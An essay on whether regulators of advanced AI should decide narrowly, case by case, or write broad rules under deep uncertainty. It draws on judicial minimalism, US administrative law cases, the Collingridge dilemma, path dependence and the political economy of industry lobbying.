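# Deciding narrowly under deep uncertainty as a strategy for regulating advanced AI

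## What it means for a regulator to decide narrowly

Judicial minimalism is the practice of settling the case at hand and leaving wider questions open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the idea its modern form in *Leaving Things Undecided* (1996). On this view, courts should give the narrowest rationale that supports the outcome, because doing so reduces both decision costs (the effort of reaching decisions) and error costs (the harm that wrong decisions do) across everyone affected. Chief Justice John Roberts put it more bluntly, saying that if a court need not decide more to dispose of a case, it must not. Judge Diane Sykes quotes him in *Minimalism and Its Limits* (2026), the text of a 2014 speech.

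Like judges, regulators of advanced AI can decide narrowly, by ruling on products and incidents one at a time, or broadly, by writing rules for the whole field when nobody knows with much confidence what it will look like in two years. The comparison is imperfect because regulators have powers that courts lack, and the industry keeps building while regulators deliberate.

### One request, four replies

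Imagine that a company has built an AI agent, meaning software that takes a goal and carries out the steps by itself. This one reads a small firm's invoices and pays them from the firm's bank account. The company asks the financial regulator whether it may release the product. The regulator could reply in four ways:

- It rules on the product. This version may go on sale, with a cap of $2,000 on any payment that no person has approved. The order covers no other agent.
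- It writes a general rule. From next January no AI agent, whoever makes it, may pay out more than $2,000 without a person's approval.
- It adopts a preparatory measure, a limited duty or power that keeps later action possible. Every developer of a payment agent must keep logs and report wrong payments within three days.
- It makes no decision. Staff write back that the agency is following developments with interest.

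The product ruling is a narrow decision and the general rule is a wide one. Sunstein's *Beyond Judicial Minimalism* (2008) describes narrow rulings as those that govern only the circumstances of the particular case. A decision's width depends on how much it settles, which can differ from how many companies it affects. The reporting duty is narrow even though it applies to every developer, because it settles almost nothing about what they may sell.

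The width of a decision is separate from its depth, which concerns the reasons given for it. Suppose the agency approves the payment agent because, in a trial on 100,000 invoices, it sent money to the wrong place less often than human bookkeepers did. People who fear AI and people who fear overregulation can both accept that reason, so the decision is shallow. Now suppose the agency refuses, on the ground that only a being who can answer for its acts may spend other people's money. That decision is deep because it takes a side in an old argument about moral responsibility, and it will alarm later developers even though it formally concerns one product. Minimalists want to avoid deep decisions. In *Testing Minimalism*, Sunstein describes them as favouring arguments that take no stand on foundational debates. The flat $2,000 cap is wide but shallow, since it binds everyone and rests on no theory.

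The staff's polite letter can be called bare waiting, because it defers a broad rule and does nothing to make later action easier. A product ruling also defers the broad rule, so people confuse the two. But to make the ruling, the agency had to collect trial data, set conditions and write down its reasons, and it can now see whether the conditions work. The agency gets none of this from the letter. The letter's effect on the company depends on whether the law requires permission to sell. If it does, as with new medicines, the product stays off the market, and if not, the company and its competitors can sell.

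### When a question is squarely presented

A question is squarely presented when a concrete dispute, product or incident forces a decision-maker to answer it. US federal courts can generally act only on such questions. Article III of the Constitution gives them power over "cases" and "controversies", and Justia's *Judicial Power and Jurisdiction Cases and Controversies* collects the tests that judges have drawn from those words. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes required a "definite and concrete" dispute between parties with opposing legal interests, and ruled out advice on hypothetical facts. As early as 1793, the justices declined to advise President Washington on the legal problems of staying neutral between England and France.

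Even a live dispute usually raises more questions than the judge has to answer. If a customer sues over $40,000 that the payment agent sent to a fraudster, the court must decide whether this contract makes the developer liable, which is the only question the case squarely presents. The court does not have to decide whether software can ever be someone's legal agent.

An agency, by contrast, can study a market or start work on a rule before anyone has complained. It can also decline to act. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows how far an agency can go in declining. Petitioners had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003, saying it lacked the authority. It added that even with the authority, acting at that time would be unwise, because the science linking human emissions to warming was not beyond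 doubt and rules for cars alone would be a "piecemeal approach".

The Court acknowledged that agencies have broad discretion over how to use their staff and money, and that courts ordinarily do not review a decision not to bring an enforcement case. Courts do review an agency's refusal to make a rule after a petition, though with great deference. The EPA still lost. The Clean Air Act orders the agency to set standards once it judges that a pollutant endangers the public, and "residual uncertainty" did not excuse it from making that judgment. If the uncertainty was too profound for any reasoned judgment, the agency had to say so. That holding depends heavily on the wording of one statute, and a looser statute might well have allowed the same refusal. Four justices dissented, including Roberts, who coined the minimalist maxim and thought the dispute was not one for a court.

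A preference for comprehensive solutions can be a reason for waiting just as easily as a preference for small ones. The EPA rejected a limited step because it was piecemeal, and offered voluntary programmes and more research instead. The majority replied that agencies seldom resolve massive problems all at once and instead "whittle away at them over time".

The pressure on an agency to act varies. Some statutes oblige it to decide an application, while a petition may oblige it to give reasons. A widely publicised accident may create no legal duty to act but a great deal of political pressure. Courts can also compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A judge who leaves a broad question open can often say truthfully that nobody needed the answer, but that defence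 is weaker for a regulator with the power to raise the question itself.

### The tools, from narrow to wide

In the United States, the narrowest tool is the individual order, which applies to one party and may grant a licence, refuse one or set conditions. Agencies issue many of these orders without a trial-like hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, few procedures are required by default, but an applicant is entitled to know why it was refused, and courts can presumptively review the final decision.

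In an enforcement action, the agency accuses a company of breaking an existing law. The outcome binds only that company, though its rivals will study the case documents for hints about what the agency will tolerate. The agency may also use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to apply a rule that it says it has the power to apply.

Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads a statute or plans to use its discretion, can apply more widely than an order to one company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), an agency can issue and withdraw guidance quickly and with little public involvement, but guidance generally lacks the force of law. Companies may feel pressure to follow it anyway, and critics suspect that some agencies welcome that pressure. A broader decision is therefore not necessarily more binding, because guidance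 can address a whole industry without having the legal force of an order to a single company.

A temporary rule binds everyone it covers. An agency may skip the usual public consultation where consultation would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and agencies sometimes use this exception to issue an interim rule they expect to replace later. A rule can also include a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

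A general rule is the broadest tool a regulator has, and the slowest to use. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, answers them, publishes the final text and then ordinarily waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House reviews significant rules before publication, and for the most economically important ones the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs. President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule" for new regulations. An agency that issues an order or a guidance document instead may be trying to avoid this process rather than following a theory of minimalism.

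### *Chenery* and the freedom to choose

An agency largely decides for itself whether to act through a general rule or an order in a single case. The classic authority is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under one plan, those purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new common stock. Although nobody alleged fraud and no rule forbade the purchases, the Commission refused to let the managers convert the shares and profit from the reorganisation. The managers argued that the Commission could outlaw such trading only by a general rule for the future.

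The Court sided with the Commission. It held that an agency must be able to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, when it has too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into "a hard and fast rule", or when the problem is too specialised and varied for a general rule to capture. The choice between general rules and case-by-case decisions lies primarily in the agency's "informed discretion".

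A regulator of AI agents could plausibly cite all three reasons. But *Chenery* permits case-by-case decisions without doing much to encourage them. In the same passage, the Court wrote that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute through rules for the future "as much as possible", since they have that power and courts do not. An agency that has ruled on forty payment agents also cannot cite lack of experience as credibly as it could when ruling on the first.

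The *Chenery* litigation shows the drawbacks of making policy case by case. The managers learned the standard only after they had bought the stock. The Court accepted this because it held that an agency may apply a new standard to past conduct if not doing so would cause greater harm. The Commission had also lost an earlier round, in 1943, because it had based its order on principles of equity that did not support the order. A regulator can keep its reasons shallow, but it must state them clearly enough for a court to follow, because the court judges an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave.

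Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that the conventional account reads far too much freedom into the case, and that constitutional doubts about making law through individual orders justify a strong presumption against the practice. If courts agreed, a US agency would find it much harder to build AI policy one product at a time.

### Deep uncertainty and the problem of timing

"Too little experience" can describe two quite different conditions. A car insurer does not know which of its customers will crash. It does have a decent model of how crashes happen, decades of records, and a loss it can count in money. That is ordinary risk. Deep uncertainty, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

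- the right model of the forces that will shape the outcome
- the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel call uncertainty deep when probabilities cannot adequately describe it. They quote an earlier analyst, Quade, who considered merely random uncertainties "among the least of our worries".

The payment agent involves both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. How often it misreads an invoice number is an ordinary risk, which a large enough trial can measure. But nobody has a tested model of what happens once two million such agents, from rival developers, start haggling with one another, or a track record for estimating how soon criminals will find the message that makes the agents empty their accounts. And people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how to weigh cheaper bookkeeping against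 the bookkeepers' jobs.

Lempert and colleagues respond to deep uncertainty by recommending robust strategies, rather than small decisions as such. These strategies do reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values, and Lempert and colleagues expect most of them to change as information comes in. RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, contrasts this with "predict-then-act", where the decision-maker settles on a forecast and then picks the best policy for it. A ruling on a single product might be robust, and so might a general rule with a review date. An agency should distrust any policy, narrow or broad, that works only if a particular forecast comes true.

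Regulators also face a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". In response, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer commitments they could later correct.

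The record since then is better than the starkest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes much of this success to cases where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they caught up. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay. It also finds control harder for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI.

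While a regulator holds back, early events can make some later choices difficult or impossible, which is called path dependence. For example, thousands of small firms may have already dismissed their bookkeepers and rebuilt their accounts around the payment agent. Companies may also turn to self-regulation, writing rules and applying them to themselves, alone or through an industry body. For example, the developers might agree among themselves on a spending cap.

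### The question under test

Both sides of the argument can cite Collingridge's dilemma. Those who favour narrow decisions can point to how little anyone knows early on, and those who favour early rules can point to how hard control becomes later. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the dispute is whether regulators who expect to get the broad questions wrong should decide only the specific issues before them, or whether industry practice, investment and lobbying will settle the broad questions while they wait.

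Several kinds of evidence bear on deciding narrowly, and each has different uses. Legal argument can show which reasons for judicial restraint also apply to agencies and which apply only to courts. Economic models show when waiting is worthwhile, given assumptions about learning and irreversible harm that may not hold for AI. Histories of earlier technologies show what regulators did and what followed, but not what would have followed had they chosen otherwise. Statistical studies compare many firms or jurisdictions, usually in industries very different from AI. The record of AI regulation up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it is short.

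## The legal argument for narrow rulings and its limits

Judges developed the argument for narrow rulings to guide their own decisions, and parts of it depend on facts specific to judges. US federal judges hold office for life and hear only the disputes that litigants bring. In constitutional cases, they can bind the country until a later court or an amendment undoes the ruling. A regulator who borrows the argument needs to know which parts depend on those facts.

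### Sunstein's four reasons

Sunstein's 1996 article gives four main reasons for deciding little. The earlier example of the customer who sues over a payment agent's $40,000 mistake helps illustrate them. The court can rule on that contract alone, or it can also announce a theory of when software acts on behalf of its owner.

The narrow ruling lowers decision costs, the work it takes to decide a case. Judges who would never agree on the theory may well agree on the contract, so they can give the customer an answer without first settling what kind of thing an AI agent is.

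A narrow ruling also limits the damage if the judges are wrong. A mistake about one contract hurts a few parties, and the next court can decline to follow it by pointing to different facts. A mistaken theory of software agency affects every developer and customer in the jurisdiction, and they will have signed contracts and bought insurance relying on it before anyone notices the error. Sunstein thinks judges who rule narrowly err less often, but he puts more weight on their errors doing less harm.

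When a court leaves the theory open, it also lets elected politicians settle the question. This matters most in constitutional law, where a broad ruling prevents legislatures from deciding it at all.

Finally, a shallow ruling shows respect for people who disagree. Sunstein calls the result an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept an outcome for their own reasons. The developer loses $40,000, but nobody has told it that its view of machines and responsibility is wrong.

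### Who does the work instead

Sunstein has also criticised minimalism. In *Problems with Minimalism* (2006), he uses the example of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who liked rulings fitted closely to the facts. He concludes that judges have no better grounds for always favouring narrow rulings than for always favouring firm rules. A narrow ruling reduces the work of the court that issues it but leaves the question open for everyone else.

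Sunstein's example is affirmative action. In 2003 the Supreme Court let universities consider race if they assessed each applicant individually, but not if they awarded a fixed number of points for it. Admissions offices then had to work out what individual assessment required, one applicant at a time, until the Court largely ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Sunstein finds the requirement of individual assessment hard to defend in principle.

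An example with invented numbers shows how the burden shifts. Suppose a ruling on one payment agent takes a regulator 200 hours of staff time, and a general rule takes 6,000. Counting only the regulator's time, separate rulings take less work than a rule for fewer than 30 products. But minimalists count the burden on everyone affected. If each developer also spends 300 hours guessing what the last order implies for its own product, and a rule would make that unnecessary, the break-even point falls to 12 products. Counting errors as well would raise that point if separate rulings fit each product better than a rule would, and lower it if developers guess in their own favour.

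Sunstein's 2008 article, *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, generalises the worry. Small steps can increase the total burden of deciding, and they can produce large errors when they leave later decisions to unreliable people. They also make the law harder to predict, which hurts anyone who has to plan. Sunstein thinks no rule can determine when a judge should rule narrowly, so judges have to decide that case by case too. He therefore does not propose a presumption against minimalism.

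The Supreme Court ran into these limits in its rulings on confessions. From 1936 it considered whether the suspect had given each disputed confession voluntarily, weighing factors from the suspect's schooling to the hours without sleep. It decided some thirty such cases over about three decades, and police officers still could not tell in advance which methods a court would allow. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) the Court stopped relying on that test alone and required officers to give set warnings before questioning anyone in custody.

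The *Miranda* rule can exclude a confession that a suspect gave freely, as the Supreme Court conceded when it reaffirmed the rule in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000). The Court kept the rule partly because a fixed warning is easier for officers to follow, and for judges to apply consistently, than a test of all the circumstances.

Defenders of narrow rulings can cite *Miranda* too, since the justices wrote their broad rule only after learning from decades of individual cases what happened in interrogation rooms. But interrogation changes slowly, and a regulator who waited for thirty rulings over thirty years before writing a rule on payment agents would be regulating products that are no longer sold.

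### Caution about new technology

Judges cite the risk of error most openly when a case involves a new technology. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had read text messages that Sergeant Jeff Quon sent on a department-issued pager. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that Quon had a right to privacy in the messages, and held that the search was reasonable anyway. This left open whether employees have such a right when they use an employer's device. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges risk error if they elaborate too fully on an emerging technology "before its role in society has become clear".

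Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but disliked the majority's reticence, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". He also predicted that lower courts would treat the majority's long discussion of a test it had declined to adopt as a heavy hint to use that test. Regulators are prone to the same habit, and an agency that discusses a question at length while saying it is deciding nothing has in effect issued guidance.

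The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). To build Android, Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code that programmers use to call ready-made functions. Citing rapid change in technology and business, the Court declined to decide whether copyright covers such code at all. It assumed that copyright does apply and found that Google's copying was fair use. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the majority had sidestepped the principal question.

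Google won after more than ten years of litigation, so it had little reason to object to a narrow ruling. Later developers are worse off because fair use depends on the facts of each use. A small company that copies an interface may have to pay for its own trial to find out whether its copying is fair use.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the most explicit of these opinions. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control of the US operation. The justices ruled two days before the ban took effect. They recalled Justice Felix Frankfurter's 1944 advice, about the legal problems of aeroplanes and radio, that judges should take care not to "embarrass the future".

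The justices left much undecided in the TikTok case. They assumed, without deciding, that a law about corporate control raises a free-speech question. They also declined to say whether Congress had favoured some kinds of speech by exempting apps for product and travel reviews, because that exemption belonged to a separate procedure for designating other foreign apps. They upheld the law because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million US users. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of the holding, since many companies collect data but few combine TikTok's size with its exposure to a foreign adversary.

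A decision can settle very little law and still have huge effects, as this ruling did for those 170 million people. The case went from filing to oral argument in less than four weeks, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave that haste as a further reason to say little. That reason doesn't apply to an agency that sets its own timetable.

### What happened after *Carpenter*

The law on phone location data is an example of what can happen after judges leave a question open. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a phone company's records of a suspect's movements without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days of those records counted as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Court described its decision as narrow. It did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period would also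 be a search, and it expressed no view on requests for data about every phone near a crime scene. Kennedy, now in dissent, objected that police and lower courts could not tell which other records the decision covered.

Police were already using the second kind of request. A geofence warrant orders a company to hand over location data for every phone inside a chosen area at a chosen time. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the justices finally returned to the subject. In the meantime, Google had worked out a procedure with law enforcement. It first supplied anonymous data for everyone in the area, then the wider movements of a shortlist of people, and finally names.

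Lower courts disagreed widely about geofence warrants. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that they are general warrants, which the Constitution forbids. In 2025 the full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether using one involved a search.

Okello Chatrie's case began with a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019. A geofence warrant covered a circle with a 150-metre radius and produced data on 19 phones, which the police narrowed to nine and then to three, including Chatrie's. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) calls it the most anticipated case of the term for people interested in the Fourth Amendment. The justices decided it on 29 June 2026, seven years after the robbery. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that police conduct a search whenever they obtain someone's phone location history from a technology company, even if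 the history covers only two hours.

The government had proposed two narrower options. The first was a grace period, under which the Fourth Amendment would not apply to requests covering less than a set number of hours. Kagan asked whether, if the limit were six hours, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The second was to examine each app or feature separately and ask whether its users had really chosen to share their data. Kagan replied that neither users nor police could know the answer in advance, "which is when the knowledge is useful". This is Sunstein's point about planning, and Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the minimalist maxim, joined the opinion.

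*Chatrie* is quite narrow in another respect. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether this particular warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which had not yet ruled on it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further. She thought the warrant's later stages were plainly invalid because it set no criteria for choosing whose movements the police could examine more closely. Police therefore know that they normally need a warrant for location history, but they don't know what makes a geofence warrant valid.

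In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito cited the TikTok opinion against the majority. He wrote that the Court had recently worried about embarrassing the future but now "exhibits no such modesty". He also had a good practical point, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered while relying in good faith on a warrant, so Chatrie would almost certainly lose whatever the justices said about searches. In July 2025 Google had also moved location history from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Alito saw the ruling as advice about an obsolete procedure. Kagan answered that precedent allows courts to settle the constitutional question first, to guide police and magistrates.

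Google thus set much of the working law on geofence searches while the legal question was open, and its own engineering decision then ended the practice. Its role partly benefited the public in Chatrie's case. Jackson notes that officers at first wanted further data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The warrant would not have stopped them. But nothing obliged Google to insist, and another company might have handed over all the data.

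The good-faith rule made the delay worse. While the law is unsettled, an officer who misjudges it has usually done so reasonably, so the defendant gains little from proving the officer wrong and the court has little need to settle the question. Regulators can create a similar problem, because a company that acted while the rules were unclear can argue that nobody had told it otherwise, and this argument gets stronger the longer regulators wait to clarify them.

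### Dickinson's case for leaving AI to the common law

The fullest recent argument for restraint in regulating AI is *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) by Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska. Dickinson argues that the future needs protection from hasty lawmaking, reversing the usual call to "future-proof" the law. He accepts that the law must sometimes change in response to technology, but wants such changes to be "rare, modest, and general". He would rely by default on the common law, the general rules on negligence, contract, fraud and similar matters that judges have built up over centuries of cases.

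He first argues that these rules already reach AI. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, for example, liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement with the required degree of fault. Defamation law has never been limited to words written by a human. A developer can therefore be liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish the statement after learning that it is false. Likewise, a shopping site with a fake countdown timer deceives its customers, and the law on deception applies regardless of the method.

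Self-driving cars are harder, as Dickinson admits. If a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, the victim may be unable to prove whether the code, the training data or some interaction between subsystems was to blame. He sets out several things courts could do:

- leave the loss where it falls, and let people insure themselves against it
- make the manufacturer pay without any proof of fault
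- presume that the manufacturer was careless unless it shows otherwise, as courts do when a surgeon leaves a pad inside a patient
- adopt a test proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who does the same task

Dickinson takes the length of this list of options as evidence that the common law can cope, but it also shows how much the common law leaves undecided. Choosing between the first option and the second would shift the cost of accidents across an entire industry, which is about as broad a decision as any regulator could make. Judges may approach that choice slowly, through individual disputes, but to reach a general answer they would need much of the same knowledge as a legislature.

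The rest of his case concerns the weaknesses of legislatures and agencies. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge society runs on is scattered among millions of people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, a legislature would need to understand sensors and software, and also how much risk people in each town would accept in return for convenience. Many of those people do not know this themselves until they have to choose. On this view, better data and better AI will not give central planners the knowledge they need, because nobody can collect what people have not yet worked out.

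Dickinson adds that the largest companies will shape whatever rules emerge. They have a great deal at stake and hold information the regulator needs, while most members of the public individually have too little at stake to organise. Officials also have skewed incentives. People blame the Food and Drug Administration when it approves a harmful drug, but are less likely to when it delays a good one, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived.

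Finally, bad rules are hard to change. US rulemaking has become so slow and exposed to litigation that a rule may be issued after the product it addresses is gone, and the agency then struggles to amend it. Dickinson's main modern example of a law outliving its purpose is a 1986 federal anti-hacking statute. On one reading, it made it a crime for employees to check private email at work, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

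Much of this is persuasive, especially on foresight, but two of his examples give only mixed support for narrow rulings. A broadly worded statute caused the problems with hacking law, but correcting it case by case took 35 years to produce a Supreme Court ruling, and lower courts disagreed for much of that time. The Food and Drug Administration already approves drugs individually, so if its officials lean towards caution, ruling on one product at a time does not change the fears behind it.

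Dickinson's article also gives little support to an agency that wants to make AI policy through orders and letters. He complains that agencies that find rulemaking too difficult turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less visible to the public and give elected politicians less control. He favors having judges apply old, general law. A regulator that cites the article to justify deciding narrowly has to explain why this criticism doesn't apply to its own informal decisions.

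### What lawsuits leave out

Dickinson trusts individual disputes to produce good general law. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted this in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, but Schauer suggested that the problem may be making law through cases at all. A judge's reasons will govern later disputes, so the judge has to imagine what those will look like. The judge tends to treat the dispute in court as typical because it is more vivid than the later ones. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

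The first payment-agent lawsuit to reach an appeal court might involve a florist who lost her savings to a fraudster. Judges with her in mind might make developers liable for every fraud. If the first claimant were instead a hedge fund that had switched off the agent's safety checks to save time, they might free developers from almost all liability. The court would learn little from either claimant about ordinary users, most of whom never sue.

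Narrow rulings only partly contain this problem. A minimalist can reply that a judge who decides only the florist's claim has said nothing about the hedge fund, but any reason worth giving covers more than one case, and later courts will look for hints whether or not the judge meant to give any, as Scalia warned in *Quon*. Schauer's argument is also weak in one respect, because it applies general findings about human judgment to judges without measuring whether rules made in deciding cases are worse than rules made by committees. They may not be, since legislators also have vivid cases in mind, usually from the news.

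Alicia Solow-Niederman, another legal scholar, asks a similar question about AI in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024). She argues that lawsuits already regulate AI and should be recognised as a form of regulation driven by private parties, who decide which claims to bring, where to bring them and when to settle. She warns that courts may generalise too far from particular facts, and that cases may come from too narrow a range of litigants and courts. Existing precedent also does not recognise all the harms that worry society. For example, a publisher whose books were used to train a model can bring a copyright claim, but a bookkeeper who loses a job to an AI payment agent probably has no claim against the agent's developer.

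Dickinson could answer that someone with no legal claim has suffered no legal wrong. That position is coherent, and his remarks on accident victims come close to it. But relying on the common law then involves judging which harms deserve a remedy, the sort of deep question minimalists hoped to avoid. Solow-Niederman's conclusion is milder than her title suggests. She credits litigation with putting issues on the public agenda and forcing companies to reveal how their systems work, and she wants lawsuits and public regulation to complement each other.

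### Does the argument carry over to regulators?

Sunstein's four reasons fare quite differently when the decision-maker is an agency.

Narrow rulings save agencies effort, as they do courts, and the saving is greater when rulemaking is slow, because an agency can issue an order on one product without spending years on a general rule. The saving shrinks as similar products accumulate. An agency with a few unusual applications can sensibly rule on each, but one with hundreds of near-identical payment agents would probably spend less effort writing a general rule.

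The argument from error costs depends on how easily the agency can correct a bad rule. A court generally follows its own precedents and can revisit a question only when a suitable case arrives. An agency can reopen a rule at any time, so its broad mistakes should do less harm than a court's, but in practice amending a US rule usually means repeating the same long procedure against companies that have adapted to the old version. The disagreement over early AI rules depends largely on how quickly agencies can make such revisions. Broad rules should worry people who share Dickinson's view of rulemaking more than people who think agencies can revise them quickly.

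Sunstein defends narrow rulings largely because they leave flexibility to politically accountable officials. This democratic reason mostly doesn't apply to regulators, who often are such officials or answer to them. If a court leaves a question open, an agency can take it up. If the agency also leaves it open, companies decide it until the legislature acts, which may never happen. An important exception is when an agency stretches an old statute to govern the whole of AI, because this takes a choice away from the legislature. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), US courts have required clear authority from Congress for decisions of that size.

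The argument from respect for people who disagree applies to AI regulation almost as well as to court rulings, but it supports shallow decisions, not narrow ones. A broad rule such as the flat payment cap can also show that respect.

Regulators can also gather information that judges cannot. A judge has to rely on what the parties supply, so a lack of information is a good reason to rule narrowly. An agency can demand test results, run its own trials and question companies that nobody has sued, so it has reason to investigate before it decides to hold back. Investigation cannot remove deep uncertainty, however, or bring together the scattered knowledge that Hayek described.

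An agency can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas courts mostly act afterwards. This delay is tolerable when money can repair the damage and victims can prove who caused it. It is much less tolerable when the loss would exceed what the developer could pay or when nobody can trace it to a particular system, so the common-law default is weakest for those harms.

In principle, agencies can also avoid Schauer's problem by choosing a typical product for their first ruling instead of waiting for complaints. But they may not choose well. Dickinson cites research by Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner which found that public enforcers have reputational reasons to pursue large, easily publicised penalties. An agency that bases its AI policy on headline cases will work from a distorted sample, as courts do, even though it could have chosen typical cases.

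### When narrowness pays

The legal arguments favour a narrow decision when most of these conditions hold:

- The regulator has investigated and still cannot write a general rule it could defend, and each ruling will teach it something useful for the next.
- The cases are few, or they differ so much that one rule would fit many of them badly.
- The people who must interpret the ruling are competent and have no strong incentive to read it in their own favour.
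- Companies and users can manage without knowing in advance how the regulator will treat them.
- Victims of a mistake can prove what happened, and compensation would make good their loss.
- A broad rule would be hard to amend if it turned out to be wrong.
- Someone accountable to the public is likely to take up the open question before private practice settles it.

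## How delay can remove the power to act later

A regulator who postpones a broad rule assumes it can be written later. Critics of narrow decisions doubt this. While an agency studies one product at a time, customers come to depend on the technology and its makers gain allies in the legislature. A court may eventually conclude that the agency never had the power to write the broad rule.

These processes are separate, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest. Some take a year or two and others take decades.

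### Money already spent

When the payment agent is new, its developer can easily require a person to approve each large payment. Customers then buy the software, dismiss their bookkeepers and promise suppliers overnight payment. If the developer adds the safeguard after that, customers have to hire someone to approve payments and renegotiate with their suppliers.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the safeguard saves each customer $2,000 in fraud. It costs $200 per customer if the developer builds it in from the start, but $6,000 if customers have to reorganise around it three years later. A rule requiring the safeguard is worth having in the first year. By the fourth year it would cost more than it saves, so an honest regulator would be right to drop the idea, even with much better evidence about the fraud.

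*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes two historical cases of this kind. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in significant numbers. In nuclear power, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into submarines, private companies followed that investment, and the other designs fell behind.

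An early choice can constrain later ones even after the original equipment is gone. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an economic history encyclopedia, gives the example of railway gauge. None of the early nineteenth-century track or rolling stock built to the standard gauge is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the existing ones.

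Regulators can still overcome sunk investment. Gans notes that governments forced a switch away from leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon after the damage became clear, even though the substitutes cost more at the time. Economists dispute how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology, and an encyclopedia entry reproduced by FindLaw presents the sceptical view. AI software is easier to change than a reactor, since a developer can update every copy overnight. Customers' staffing and contracts are harder to change, so a regulator worried about sunk investment should watch them more closely than the code.

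### The industry as an interest group

In *Regulating AI*, Stanford political economist Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race in which officials try to learn how to regulate a new industry before it becomes powerful enough to stop them. Callander argues that officials can learn only a little in a laboratory. To find out what AI does to society, they have to let people use it, but that use also makes the industry bigger and politically stronger.

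Callander asks whether a policymaker who has learned the right answer will still be able to impose it, whereas the usual worry is about learning it too late. Other economists, including Gans, as well as Acemoglu and Lensman in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study how fast to adopt a technology while society learns about its risks.

A large market share does not automatically bring political power. Politicians care about votes, so a group's influence depends on how many votes it can deliver, directly or indirectly. Callander names four things that matter:

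- the number of voters in the industry and its value chain
- how sympathetic the public is to its message
- how much money it has
- where its voters live, given the electoral rules

A payment-agent developer might have $10 billion in revenue and 300 employees, all in one city. It would have money but employ few voters. Once 400,000 small firms across the country depended on its product, every legislator would have constituents who would complain about a new restriction, and the developer might not have to organise the complaints.

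Callander's main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the huge market valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Lobbying on AI has grown too. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 lobbyist hirings in 2023, up from 1,552 a year earlier.

The race can also distort which technologies companies develop. The first companies to enter a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants know this, so they copy that approach rather than try one that a standard might shut out. Callander regards this as pure waste. Society benefits from engineers' practice when that practice puts a technology ahead, but it gets no such benefit from a lead won by lobbying.

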